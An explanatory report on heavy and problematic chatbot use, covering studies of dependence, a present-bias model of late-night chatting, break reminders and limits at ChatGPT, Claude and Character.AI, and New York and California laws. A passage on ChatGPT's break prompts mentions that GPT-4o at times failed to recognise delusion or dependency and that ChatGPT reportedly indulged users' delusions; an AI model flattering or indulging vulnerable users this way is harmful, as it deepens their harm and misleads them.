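# Who should limit heavy chatbot use: the user, the model or the provider?

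## What is heavy use of a chatbot, and why might a person need help to limit it?

An AI chatbot is a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Another chatbot, Character.AI, lets people talk with invented characters. People use chatbots for help with work and homework, for advice and for company, and some use them more than they want to. Limits can come from the user, the AI model that writes the replies, the provider (the company that runs the chatbot and decides its interface, rules and prices) or the state.

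Suppose Ruth starts work at seven and decides over lunch to put her phone away at eleven that night. At ten she opens a chatbot to get help with an awkward email to her sister. The email takes twenty minutes. Then she asks about the quarrel behind the email, and about an older quarrel behind that one, and at one in the morning she is still typing. She enjoys most of it. The next day she is slow and irritable at work, and over lunch she makes the same plan.

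Whether Ruth needs help, and what kind, depends on more than the hour at which she stopped.

### Heavy use, problematic use and emotional dependence

Heavy use means using a chatbot far more than is typical, measured by time, messages or frequency. It is not necessarily a problem, since a programmer who consults a chatbot all day may be using it exactly as she intends. Researchers also define it differently, so a heavy user in one paper may be an average user in another. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, counted as a "power user" anyone who on some day ranked among the top 1,000 people by messages sent in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked people how often they used each of 13 chatbots and used each person's highest answer.

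Chatbot use is problematic when a person struggles to control it and it displaces sleep, work or relationships. Researchers usually measure it with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu, Chen and Yang published in 2024. People rate how far they agree with eleven statements on topics such as preoccupation with ChatGPT, trouble regulating its use, lost sleep, hiding the use from others, and turning to it to relieve anxiety. The scale is based on older ones for internet use, smartphones and gaming, and Suh and colleagues repeat a warning from that older literature that frequent use is not a problem unless the person's control or daily life has suffered. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) takes the same view of teenagers' use of companion chatbots.

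A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they feel they need it and are distressed when it is unavailable. Researchers measure this with a chatbot version of the Affective Dependence Scale, in which people rate statements, for example that they could not bear to lose access.

Heavy use, problematic use and dependence can occur separately. Someone who talks to a companion character for fifteen minutes a night and panics when the service goes down is dependent without being a heavy user. Ruth lost control of her chatbot use one evening and lost sleep as a result, which starts to look like problematic use if it happens most weeks. But nothing so far suggests she would miss the chatbot if it vanished.

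Some researchers go further and speak of addiction. According to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, researchers found all six of the usual components of a behavioural addiction in 318 online posts, including withdrawal (feeling sad or anxious away from the bot), tolerance (needing more of it to feel satisfied) and relapse. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examined posts from two Reddit communities and found that the most common concern was trouble with self-regulation, which accounted for nearly 39% of the posts sorted by theme. This is to be expected, since one of the communities is called ChatbotAddiction. Such posts show that some people try to stop and fail, but not how many.

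They also don't establish a disorder. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found too little evidence to show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. "Problematic use" is the more cautious term, and it is enough to explain why Ruth, even without a diagnosis, wants a limit so she can be asleep by midnight.

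### What the studies of heavy users found

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the newsletter Platformer calculated that this share of users was 1.2 million people.

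The 0.15% estimate covers something close to emotional dependence. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, so someone who writes code with ChatGPT for ten hours a day and neglects everything else may not be counted. Rare cases are also hard to count. Among 10,000 users, a detector that caught every real case and wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand would find the 15 real cases and add about 10 false ones. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods do, so the 0.15% is best read as an order of magnitude.

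The best-known experiment on how chatbot use affects people comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people and analysed the 981 who completed the study. Each participant received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a way of chatting (text, a neutral voice, or a warmer and more expressive "engaging" voice) with a kind of topic (personal, non-personal, or the participant's choice). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

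People spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day using the chatbot, ranging from about one minute for the lightest user to 27.65 for the heaviest. Those who spent more time finished the month lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). All four results hold after adjusting for each person's earlier score, and chance alone would very rarely produce them. When Phang and colleagues split the same people into tenths by total time, the clear falls in socialising and clear rises in dependence and problematic use appeared in the top tenths.

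The experiment can't show that long chats make people lonely, because the researchers randomly assigned how participants chatted and about what, but participants chose how long to chat. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup. Someone else may have become lonely first and gone to the chatbot for comfort. Adjusting for loneliness on day one doesn't account for what happened on day ten. Fang and colleagues say they cannot establish causation. They also had no group that went without a chatbot, so even the slight average fall in loneliness over the month could be due to the season. To test the effect of time, an experimenter would have to cap chat time for a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare them with the rest.

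A second difficulty, which matters more for the subject of limits, is that the coefficients come from a range of use that most people would call light. The heaviest user in the experiment averaged under half an hour a day, whereas Ruth spent three hours with the chatbot in one night.

Where researchers have assigned chatbot use, they have mostly found little:

- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. That summary gives no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved the more habit-forming of the two.
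- Suh and colleagues went back to the participants of a 2024 experiment, some of whom had spent at least ten minutes a day for five weeks talking to a chatbot about social and emotional matters. A year later they found no reliable difference between those people and the ones who had carried on as normal, in dependence, problematic use or loneliness. (With 114 people left, they could have missed a modest one.)

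One result points the other way. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) returned to the 28-day experiment to examine whom people said they would rather talk to about personal issues. In the group assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed in the group assigned non-personal topics. Because the topics were assigned at random, a causal reading is much more reasonable here than for time spent, though people's stated preferences may differ from what they do. Shi and colleagues also argue that emotional use often begins by accident during an ordinary task, as it did with Ruth's email.

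Four or five weeks is a short time to study a habit, but in 2026 two teams published follow-ups of about a year. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to do so at the end. Heavier users at the end spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time in person reported lower well-being. The overall association is statistically significant but very small. When the three links are multiplied together, a difference of one standard deviation in intensity goes with a difference of about 0.02 in well-being. The last two links also come from a single survey, so the order could be the reverse, and people who see little of others may turn to the chatbot. The study probably understates the extremes, since the most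 intensive users at the start were less likely to answer the second survey.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using Character.AI altogether. Many people quit or gradually stop using a chatbot without anyone making them.

In the other follow-up, Suh and colleagues studied what predicts problematic use a year ahead. People with stronger motives of any kind for using AI in 2024 scored higher on problematic use in 2025, and what they used it for accounted for more of this link than how often they used it. For overall motivation, the path through emotional purposes (managing feelings, getting over difficulties) had a strength of 0.32, compared with 0.10 for the path through frequency. Some of this may reflect overlap between the questionnaires, because the problematic-use scale includes turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. Problematic-use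 scores were also low, with only seven of the 114 people averaging above the scale's midpoint.

The pattern of use might be a better guide than the amount. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, 74 of whom agreed that they were dependent on them. These self-described dependent users typically turned to a chatbot several times a day, while the others did so several times a week. Their use had also "increased a lot", while the others' had increased a little. Neither how long ago they had started using chatbots nor how long a single session lasted distinguished the two groups.

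This is a problem for any limit that starts a clock when a conversation opens, because a student who asks a chatbot forty questions a day, two minutes at a time, will never trigger it. But there are two reasons to treat the finding with caution. First, the participants defined dependence partly as constant use, so we would expect those who called themselves dependent to report using chatbots often. Second, Milton and colleagues counted only large differences between the groups, so they could have missed a moderate link with session length.

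Their participants also had a different problem from Ruth's. Hardly any used chatbots for company. They worried about handing over their schoolwork and decisions to chatbots and about losing the ability to manage without them, and they mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales of dependence. A bedtime limit would do little for them, though it might help Ruth a good deal. Economists have studied her kind of problem for decades.

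### Why the plan made at noon fails at night

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, which leads people to reverse their plans when the moment comes. The economist David Laibson set out the standard model in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). In his model, a person counts present gains and losses in full and multiplies all later ones by an extra factor smaller than one, written β (beta). The full version also discounts the distant future more than the near future, but over a single night this difference hardly matters.

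Say that chatting tonight is worth 6 to Ruth and costs her 8 tomorrow, in tiredness and bad temper, and that her β is 0.6. At noon both amounts lie in the future, so both shrink:

0.6 × (6 − 8) = −1.2

The late chat is a bad deal and she decides against it. At eleven at night the pleasure is in front of her and counts in full, while the morning still shrinks:

6 − 0.6 × 8 = 6 − 4.8 = +1.2

So she chats. She has learned nothing new since lunch, and the chat and the morning are worth the same as before. Only the time at which she decides has changed. With a β of 1, she would get −2 at both hours and go to bed. In this example, she reverses her decision whenever β is below 0.75.

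(The numbers are for illustration. The studies above did not estimate β for chatbot users, and the nearest thing to a test is discouraging: Suh and colleagues found almost no correlation, 0.06, between a person's general impulsiveness and problematic use a year later. Impulsiveness is a looser notion than present bias, and the most impulsive participants had tended to drop out, so this doesn't sink the idea. People also stay up for other reasons, such as loneliness or having nobody else to ask.)

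At eleven o'clock, Ruth judges that she will be 1.2 better off if she goes on. A limit will stop her only if overriding it immediately makes her worse off by more than 1.2. Dismissing a message with one tap makes her worse off by perhaps 0.1, so she will dismiss it. A penalty that arrives the next day has to be above 2, because she also discounts it to 0.6 of its size (0.6 × 2 = 1.2).

A reminder might still work if it makes the coming morning vivid enough to raise her β from 0.6 to above 0.75 for a minute, because she would then choose to stop. A pop-up is unlikely to have that large an effect, especially by the twentieth night.

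A person can override a soft limit at once with some effort or delay, but nobody can override a hard limit until it expires. A hard limit would stop Ruth on an ordinary night, but it would also shut her out on a night when the chat matters. If her sister were in hospital abroad and Ruth needed help with forms and flights, the chat might be worth 10. Even at noon she would have wanted it, since 10 − 8 is positive. A soft limit works on both nights if the effort or delay of overriding it takes 1.5 off the chat's value. On the ordinary night, overriding would leave her with 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so she stops. On the urgent night, it would leave her with 10 − 4.8 − 1.5 = 3.7, so she carries on.

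It is hard to choose the right strength for a soft limit. For a friend of Ruth's with a β of 0.4, the pull of an ordinary night is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, and the same soft limit does not stop the friend. A provider that sets one delay for all its users will annoy some of them and fail to stop others.

Ruth can also use a commitment device, which is a way for a person to make their own later choice harder or impossible. One example is an app blocker whose password a flatmate keeps. Researchers have run field trials of such devices for phones and social media. At noon, avoiding tonight's chat is worth 1.2 to Ruth, so she will accept up to that much bother to set the device up.

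But she will do so only if she sees the reversal coming. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished "sophisticated" people, who foresee their own present bias, from "naive" ones, who don't. A naive Ruth assumes that at eleven she will weigh things as she does at noon. She predicts 6 − 8 = −2 and concludes that she will stop without help, so she sees no point in spending even a minute on a blocker. Then she chats until one. She ought to learn from last night's failure, but she can easily blame it on the quarrel.

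Most people are probably somewhere in between, a case that O'Donoghue and Rabin took up in *Choice and Procrastination* (2001). Suppose Ruth knows that she has a weakness but puts her β at 0.7. She expects a pull of 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 and picks a limit with a penalty of 0.5 for overriding it. The real pull is 1.2, so she overrides the limit and ends up worse off than with no limit, because she loses the sleep and also incurs the penalty. The pull may be harder to forecast with a chatbot than with a game or a video feed, if Shi and colleagues are right that personal talk grows out of ordinary tasks, such as the email Ruth was planning.

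So limits that users must switch on will tend to miss people who don't know they need them. A default limit, which applies unless the user changes it, also reaches those people, but it restrains them only if changing it is slow. If Ruth can turn it off with one tap at eleven o'clock, it won't restrain her.

### The possible limits, from weakest to strongest

The measures below are ordered by how hard they make it for a person to keep using the chatbot. The order is rough, because a well-timed remark from a chatbot may persuade someone to stop when a ten-minute delay would only irritate them.

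| Limit | What carrying on costs | Who can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage figures, such as hours or number of chats this week | Nothing | The provider, by choice or because the state requires it; the user, with a phone's own counter |
| Break prompt: an interface message that suggests a pause | One tap | The provider or the state; the user, with an alarm |
| Model-initiated advice: a suggestion to stop or rest that the model itself writes in the conversation | Ignoring it, or arguing | The model, as its provider has trained it; the user, by asking for it beforehand |
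| The model declines to go on | Opening a new conversation | The model, if its provider allows this |
| Soft limit that the user chooses | The effort or delay that the user picked | The user, with tools from the provider or the phone's maker |
| Default soft limit | The delay, or a change of settings | The provider or the state |
| Hard limit that the user chooses | Switching to another chatbot | The user, with a provider or blocker to enforce it |
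| Session cap: a rule that blocks further use after a set time or number of messages | Switching to another chatbot | The provider, or the state for some providers |
| Session cap at every provider | Finding a service outside the law's reach, or running a model at home | The state |

As the third column shows, a model can advise and perhaps refuse, but anything stronger needs someone with control over the account, the device or the law. A hard limit at one provider is only a soft limit for anyone with a second chatbot on their phone, because they can get around it by opening the other app and explaining the quarrel again.

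A plan allowance, the amount of computing that a subscription includes, can also end a late-night session. But providers set it because of cost, so it runs out when the user has used that amount, whether that happens at night or at four in the afternoon.

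## Which limits do AI products offer or impose?

Chatbot providers have mostly built the weaker limits in that table, which users can bypass with a single tap. They have built stronger limits only for people under 18, and one provider eventually banned teenagers from its main product.

### ChatGPT

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI began showing a pop-up to people in long ChatGPT sessions. The sample in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the user has been chatting a while and asks, "is this a good time for a break?" Neither of its two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", mentions stopping. People apparently have to click or tap through the pop-up to continue, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*. OpenAI decides when the pop-up appears and said it would keep adjusting the timing, but it did not announce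 how many minutes of chatting trigger it.

OpenAI says its break prompts are meant to help people stay in control of their time, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In the same announcement, it admits that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Engadget connects the prompts to press reports about users whose delusions ChatGPT had indulged, and suggests that a pause at least gives people time to check whether ChatGPT's answers are correct. A five-minute break would be long enough for that, but the prompt wouldn't get Ruth to bed, because she could dismiss it with one tap on "Keep chatting".

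Teenagers now get more reminders than adults do. OpenAI increased the frequency in July 2026 to build balanced habits while leaving teenagers free to learn and create, according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). A month later it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users under 18 that shows a reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to the CNN report in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). A sixteen-year-old who started at ten o'clock, as Ruth did, would see the reminder at half past eleven. A student who asks forty two-minute questions over a day would never see it, because they add up to 80 minutes.

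OpenAI puts people in the teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Some adults will therefore get the teen reminders by mistake until they verify their age.

Quiet hours are a much stronger measure. A parent links their account to their child's and chooses hours when ChatGPT won't work on the child's account. In its first announcement of parental controls, OpenAI presented these settings as optional so that each family could choose what suited it, and quiet hours are off until a parent schedules them. In August 2026 a parent could set only one period, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. Parents can now set several, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, so they can block both the school day and the night.

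The teenager can't change the blocked hours while the accounts are linked, but can unlink them at any time, and OpenAI then tells the parent. So this is a soft limit with an unusual deterrent, perhaps an argument with the parent the next morning. At eleven at night, a teenager with Ruth's present bias will discount that argument, though in many families the prospect will still be enough to deter them. But the block covers only the linked account, so a teenager can avoid both the block and the argument by using another company's chatbot.

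Accounts differ on whether teenagers can set quiet hours for themselves. CNN reported that both teenagers and parents could. In its announcement, OpenAI says both can set study hours, when ChatGPT guides students through problems step by step, but it mentions only parents for quiet hours. If CNN is right, a teenager who wants help with self-control can block ChatGPT at night, which an adult can't do within the product.

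The controls may not take effect promptly. The Family Online Safety Institute tested an earlier version with a simulated teenage account in November 2025 and found delays in enforcement, among other weaknesses, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI has changed the product since then (and joined the institute as a member in 2026), but it still warns that some changes may apply only to new conversations, without saying which changes. If a parent sets quiet hours at midnight to end a chat already under way, the chat may continue.

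### Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, leaves the choice of limit to the user. On 9 July 2026 it launched a test version of Reflect, a page in Claude's settings where users can review their past use and set break reminders and quiet hours. Both are off until the user turns them on.

Users can set a break reminder to appear after they have spent a chosen amount of time with Claude in a day. Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* lists options including 15, 30 and 45 minutes and a few hours. When the message appears, the user can stop chatting, snooze it or dismiss it. A daily total suits short, frequent use better than a session clock does. The student with forty two-minute questions would reach a 45-minute reminder during the twenty-third.

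Users set quiet hours by picking days of the week and a start and end time for each. Anyone who opens Claude during those hours sees a reminder that they set the time aside, and can press "Continue" or come back later. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes this only for people who open Claude, so Ruth might see nothing if she is already typing when her quiet hours begin at eleven. She could start them at ten instead, but at ten she has an email to write, which is a good reason to press "Continue", and she only brings up the quarrel afterwards.

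Anthropic says that neither limit is "a hard lock", and its *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) calls them reminders of the user's own preferences. This gives them an advantage over ChatGPT's prompt. Users can easily resent a company asking whether now is a good time for a break, whereas Claude's message reminds Ruth of what she decided at noon. It may make her think a little more about the next morning, but she can press "Continue" just as easily.

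The company says it built the feature because people it interviewed wanted to understand how AI should fit into their daily lives. It took advice from the Family Online Safety Institute, from Boston Children's Hospital's Digital Wellness Lab and from a programme at the MIT Media Lab. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* notes that it is odd to use Claude to help people decide when not to use Claude. The page also suggests ways to get more out of the chatbot, which fits poorly with a break reminder.

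The usage figures may matter more than the reminders for someone who doesn't yet know they need a limit. A naive Ruth, who expects to stop by herself every night, might reconsider if she saw that her busiest hour was midnight. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* lists the most active day, the peak hour, the number of conversations and the main topics, but not total time. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, told Engadget that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when work on the feature began.

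The figures also leave out private "incognito" chats and everything done in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a programmer who works there all day would see little of that use. Claude prepares the recap only when someone opens the page, and people who don't suspect a problem have less reason to open it.

These settings are separate from Anthropic's plan allowances and from Claude's tendency to tell people to go to sleep, which Fortune (2026) reported two months before the settings existed.

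### Character.AI

Character.AI also began with a reminder for all users after an hour with a chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Then, on 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for people under 18 by 25 November.

Before its ban on teenagers chatting with its characters took effect, Character.AI capped their chat time. The cap started at two hours a day and fell over the following weeks, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Teenagers could not dismiss it. They can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to *Character.AI*, a guide by Australia's eSafety Commissioner. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about 10% of the company's 20 million users were affected, or about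 two million people.

Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators. Some concerned content, and others concerned how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the conversation itself may do harm, a time cap is only a partial answer, because teenagers can still have the same conversations during the permitted two hours. The company also had legal reasons to act, since several families were suing it, including one whose child had died by suicide. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the decision "wasn't a very hard" one, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*.

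Lowering a cap in steps seems kinder than a sudden ban, but it helps some users much more than others. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers using it for as long as seven hours a day. A teenager with that habit lost five hours on the first day of the two-hour cap and had about four weeks to adjust before the ban. Someone who depends on a character but talks to it for only fifteen minutes a night wouldn't reach even a one-hour cap, so for them the ban was still sudden.

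Many teenagers were upset. WDEF quotes Olga Lopez, aged 13, on losing the memories made with the bots, and another teenager who used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes posts of grief and frustration across Reddit, including one from a teenager who had cried for days. These accounts show that the ban hurt some people badly, but not how common that was, since teenagers who didn't mind the ban had little reason to post about it.

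People outside the company gave more serious warnings. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley feared that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state for a public service announcement. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project represents families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step", but told Nolan that the company had not dealt with the possible psychological impact of cutting off young people who had become dependent, or with the design features that had made them dependent. Adults would still use a product with those features.

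Others disagreed about how much credit the company deserved. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said that in 30 years of litigation no other company had taken responsibility this way. Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared the move to age ratings for films and video games and approved of a company setting its own boundaries. Megan Garcia, the first to sue Character.AI after her son's death, considered the age check meaningless unless the company explained how it would work.

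Garcia's doubt was reasonable. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that it is easy to sign up with a false age and that young people still get in, though it describes the evidence as anecdotal, and the evidence comes partly from TikTok. Character.AI said it was introducing a new system to check ages. If that system fails often, the ban may mainly affect teenagers who gave their real age.

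Research with users suggests a middle course. Namvarpour and colleagues found that some users supported sensible limits for minors but saw abrupt, total restrictions as harmful, because some teenagers had come to rely on the chatbot to cope. These users wanted time to adjust and something to replace the chatbot. Many of the teenagers whose posts appear in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) already wanted to cut down and were asking strangers how. The paper recommends casual, non-judgmental nudges over blunt notifications and commands. This recommendation draws on studies of social media, however, and friendly nudges are among the easiest limits to dismiss.

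404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a later backlash by Character.AI users against other usage limits. The users were also angry about ads, stricter content filters and a smaller choice of models, so the backlash is weak evidence of how people feel about usage limits alone.

### Other chatbots, and blockers from outside

The best-known controls on other products mostly let parents decide whether a child can use a chatbot at all, not for how long. When Nolan wrote about the Character.AI ban, Meta had announced that parents would be able to stop their children from chatting with its AI characters on Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI app. They would also be able to block particular characters and see summaries of the topics discussed. Snapchat has let parents turn off replies from its chatbot, My AI, since 2024, and Google lets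 parents turn off its chatbot, Gemini, through its parental-control app, Family Link. It is less clear what Replika, a companion app for adults, offers users who want to cut back.

An adult who wants a firmer limit can set one outside the chatbot. Apple's Screen Time and Android's Digital Wellbeing can limit daily minutes in any app, including ChatGPT. When the time runs out, the phone covers or closes the app. The owner can usually override this in a few taps, but on an iPhone a friend can choose the Screen Time passcode and keep it secret. Website blockers for computers, such as Cold Turkey and Freedom, let a person lock a block in place until a chosen time.

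These tools work less well for chatbots than for games. Ruth can reach the same conversation through an app, a phone's browser or a laptop, so she has to block all three, as well as any other chatbot she might turn to. Some chatbots are built into apps that people need for other reasons, so someone who uses these tools to block My AI has to block all of Snapchat, including chats with friends. A daily time limit would count Ruth's useful twenty minutes on the email the same as the two hours after it, so blocking certain hours would probably suit her better.

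People also have to turn these tools on. Schenck (2026) reports in *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* that, at a trial of Meta, a former data scientist at the company showed how few teenagers had used optional features such as Instagram's Take a Break. Meta now turns Take a Break on by default for teenagers. Claude's users still have to turn on its reminders themselves.

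| Limit | Who sets it | When it applies | What happens | How to carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break prompt | OpenAI | During long sessions | A pop-up suggests a break | Tap "Keep chatting" |
| ChatGPT for Teens break reminder | OpenAI | After 90 minutes of use within three hours | A message encourages a break | Ignore the advice |
| ChatGPT quiet hours | A parent with a linked account | At the hours the parent chose | ChatGPT stops working on the teenager's account | Unlink the accounts, which alerts the parent |
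| Claude break reminder | The user | After a chosen amount of use in a day | A message suggests a break | Snooze or dismiss it |
| Claude quiet hours | The user | On opening Claude at the chosen hours | A message recalls the user's plan | Press "Continue" |
| Character.AI reminder | Character.AI | After an hour with a chatbot | A message notes the time | Ignore it |
| Character.AI cap for under-18s (October to November 2025) | Character.AI | After two hours in a day, later less | Chat stops for the day | Give a false age or use another chatbot |
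| Character.AI ban for under-18s | Character.AI | Always, since 25 November 2025 | No open-ended chat | Give a false age or use another chatbot |
| Meta's block on AI characters (announced in 2025) | A parent | Whenever the parent turns it on | The teenager can't chat with the characters | Use another chatbot |
| Phone app limit | The user or a parent | After a daily total or at set hours | The phone covers or closes the app | Override it, unless someone else has the passcode |
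| Website blocker | The user | At the chosen hours | The site doesn't load | Use another device, or wait |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI do not appear to let adults set a hard limit on their own use. The closest option is ChatGPT's parental controls. OpenAI ends these when a user turns 18, but its guidance says the account holder can choose to set them up again. A nineteen-year-old might therefore be able to let a parent control their quiet hours. This would still be a soft limit, because either of them can unlink the accounts, and Ruth would have to ask her mother to take part.

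A stronger limit would not be hard to build. Anthropic already stores a user's quiet hours and detects when that user opens Claude, so it could offer an optional version without the "Continue" button. Or it could keep the button but make it work only after a ten-minute wait, so that Ruth could still use Claude on the night her sister is in hospital.

Researchers have tried many such designs. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists some of them, including a screen that gradually fades after long unintended use, a bar that delays an action long enough for the user to undo it, and a system that holds back the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds so that people think first. Some were meant to improve people's decisions rather than to limit the time they spend. But a short delay before each answer would at least affect the student with forty quick questions.

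### Do these features change how much people use chatbots?

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how ChatGPT's break prompts, Claude's reminders or Character.AI's cap affect people's use or well-being. OpenAI has promised to measure and publish what it learns about ChatGPT for Teens. The new evaluations it announced with the launch test how its models handle subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, so they won't show whether late-night reminders get users to go to bed.

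*Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It is a field study of a tool that shows chatbot users messages about risks as they chat. Participants spent one week with the messages off and a second week with them on. The researchers asked them whether they had used chatbots more, less or about the same in the second week, and whether the messages came too often. Participants could answer the second question by saying they hadn't noticed any messages.

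The study offers some evidence on whether people put up with such messages, but it is a weak test of whether the messages reduce use. They are mainly about risk, not time. Everyone had the week without messages first, so an exam or a holiday in the second week could look like an effect of the messages. People are also poor judges of their own screen time, and after a week of warnings they may feel they ought to report less use.

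A provider could run a much better test with little effort. OpenAI could show the break prompt to a randomly chosen half of its users for three months, then compare how long and how late each half chats and how often they come straight back after a break. It would also need to ask some of them about their sleep and their use of other chatbots, because Ruth's move to another app would look like a success in OpenAI's own records.

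Character.AI may already hold useful data. In November 2025, it removed chat for 17-year-olds but kept it for 18-year-olds. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so researchers could compare their sleep, loneliness and chatbot use before and after the change. False ages would make the comparison less accurate, since a 17-year-old who had claimed to be 19 would have kept access. Researchers would therefore have to find out people's real ages and count everyone under 18 as subject to the ban, including those who got around it.

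## Which limits does the law require of chatbot providers?

Some governments now require limits that providers used to offer by choice. By July 2026, 12 US states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. New York and California have each passed two, and China has national rules. On length of use, these laws mostly require on-screen messages. The main exception is a California law that will cap chat time for people under 18 from July 2027, unless a parent changes the cap.

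### New York's notice every three hours

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires providers to notify users, adults as well as children, that they are not communicating with a human. Providers must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues, according to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025).

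The state's governor presented this duty as a way to "interrupt extended use" in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. But the notice doesn't have to mention stopping, or even the time. Ruth would have received the first repeat at one in the morning, and she already knew the fact it contained.

Ruth might not have seen it at all. The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by combining memory of earlier conversations, unprompted questions about emotions and ongoing dialogue about personal matters. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* also lists an exemption for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. If Ruth was using a general assistant, its provider could argue that the exemption applies, even though she spent most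 of the night on a family quarrel. The definitions also don't specify when an interaction stops "continuing", so it is unclear whether timing starts again after a twenty-minute pause.

The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, according to the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025). The money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

### California's break reminder for known minors

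California's SB 243, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, comes closer to limiting use. If a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The full text is in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

SB 243 covers more products than New York's law because it defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. The chatbot must be able to meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The exemption for work tools applies only to chatbots that people use solely for work, which would be hard to claim for ChatGPT.

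According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, New York's duties apply to all users, while California's break reminder is only for users the provider knows are minors. A fifteen-year-old who signed up as a twenty-year-old gets no reminder unless the provider finds out their real age.

SB 243's three-hour threshold is also high. ChatGPT for Teens shows its reminder after 90 minutes. The law would require only two reminders for a teenager who spent seven hours with a chatbot in one sitting.

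Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

### California's time limits for minors

SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further. From 1 July 2027, a provider that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must by default limit them to one hour per continuous session and to two hours a day across all the companion chatbots it controls. The provider must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though the memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17.

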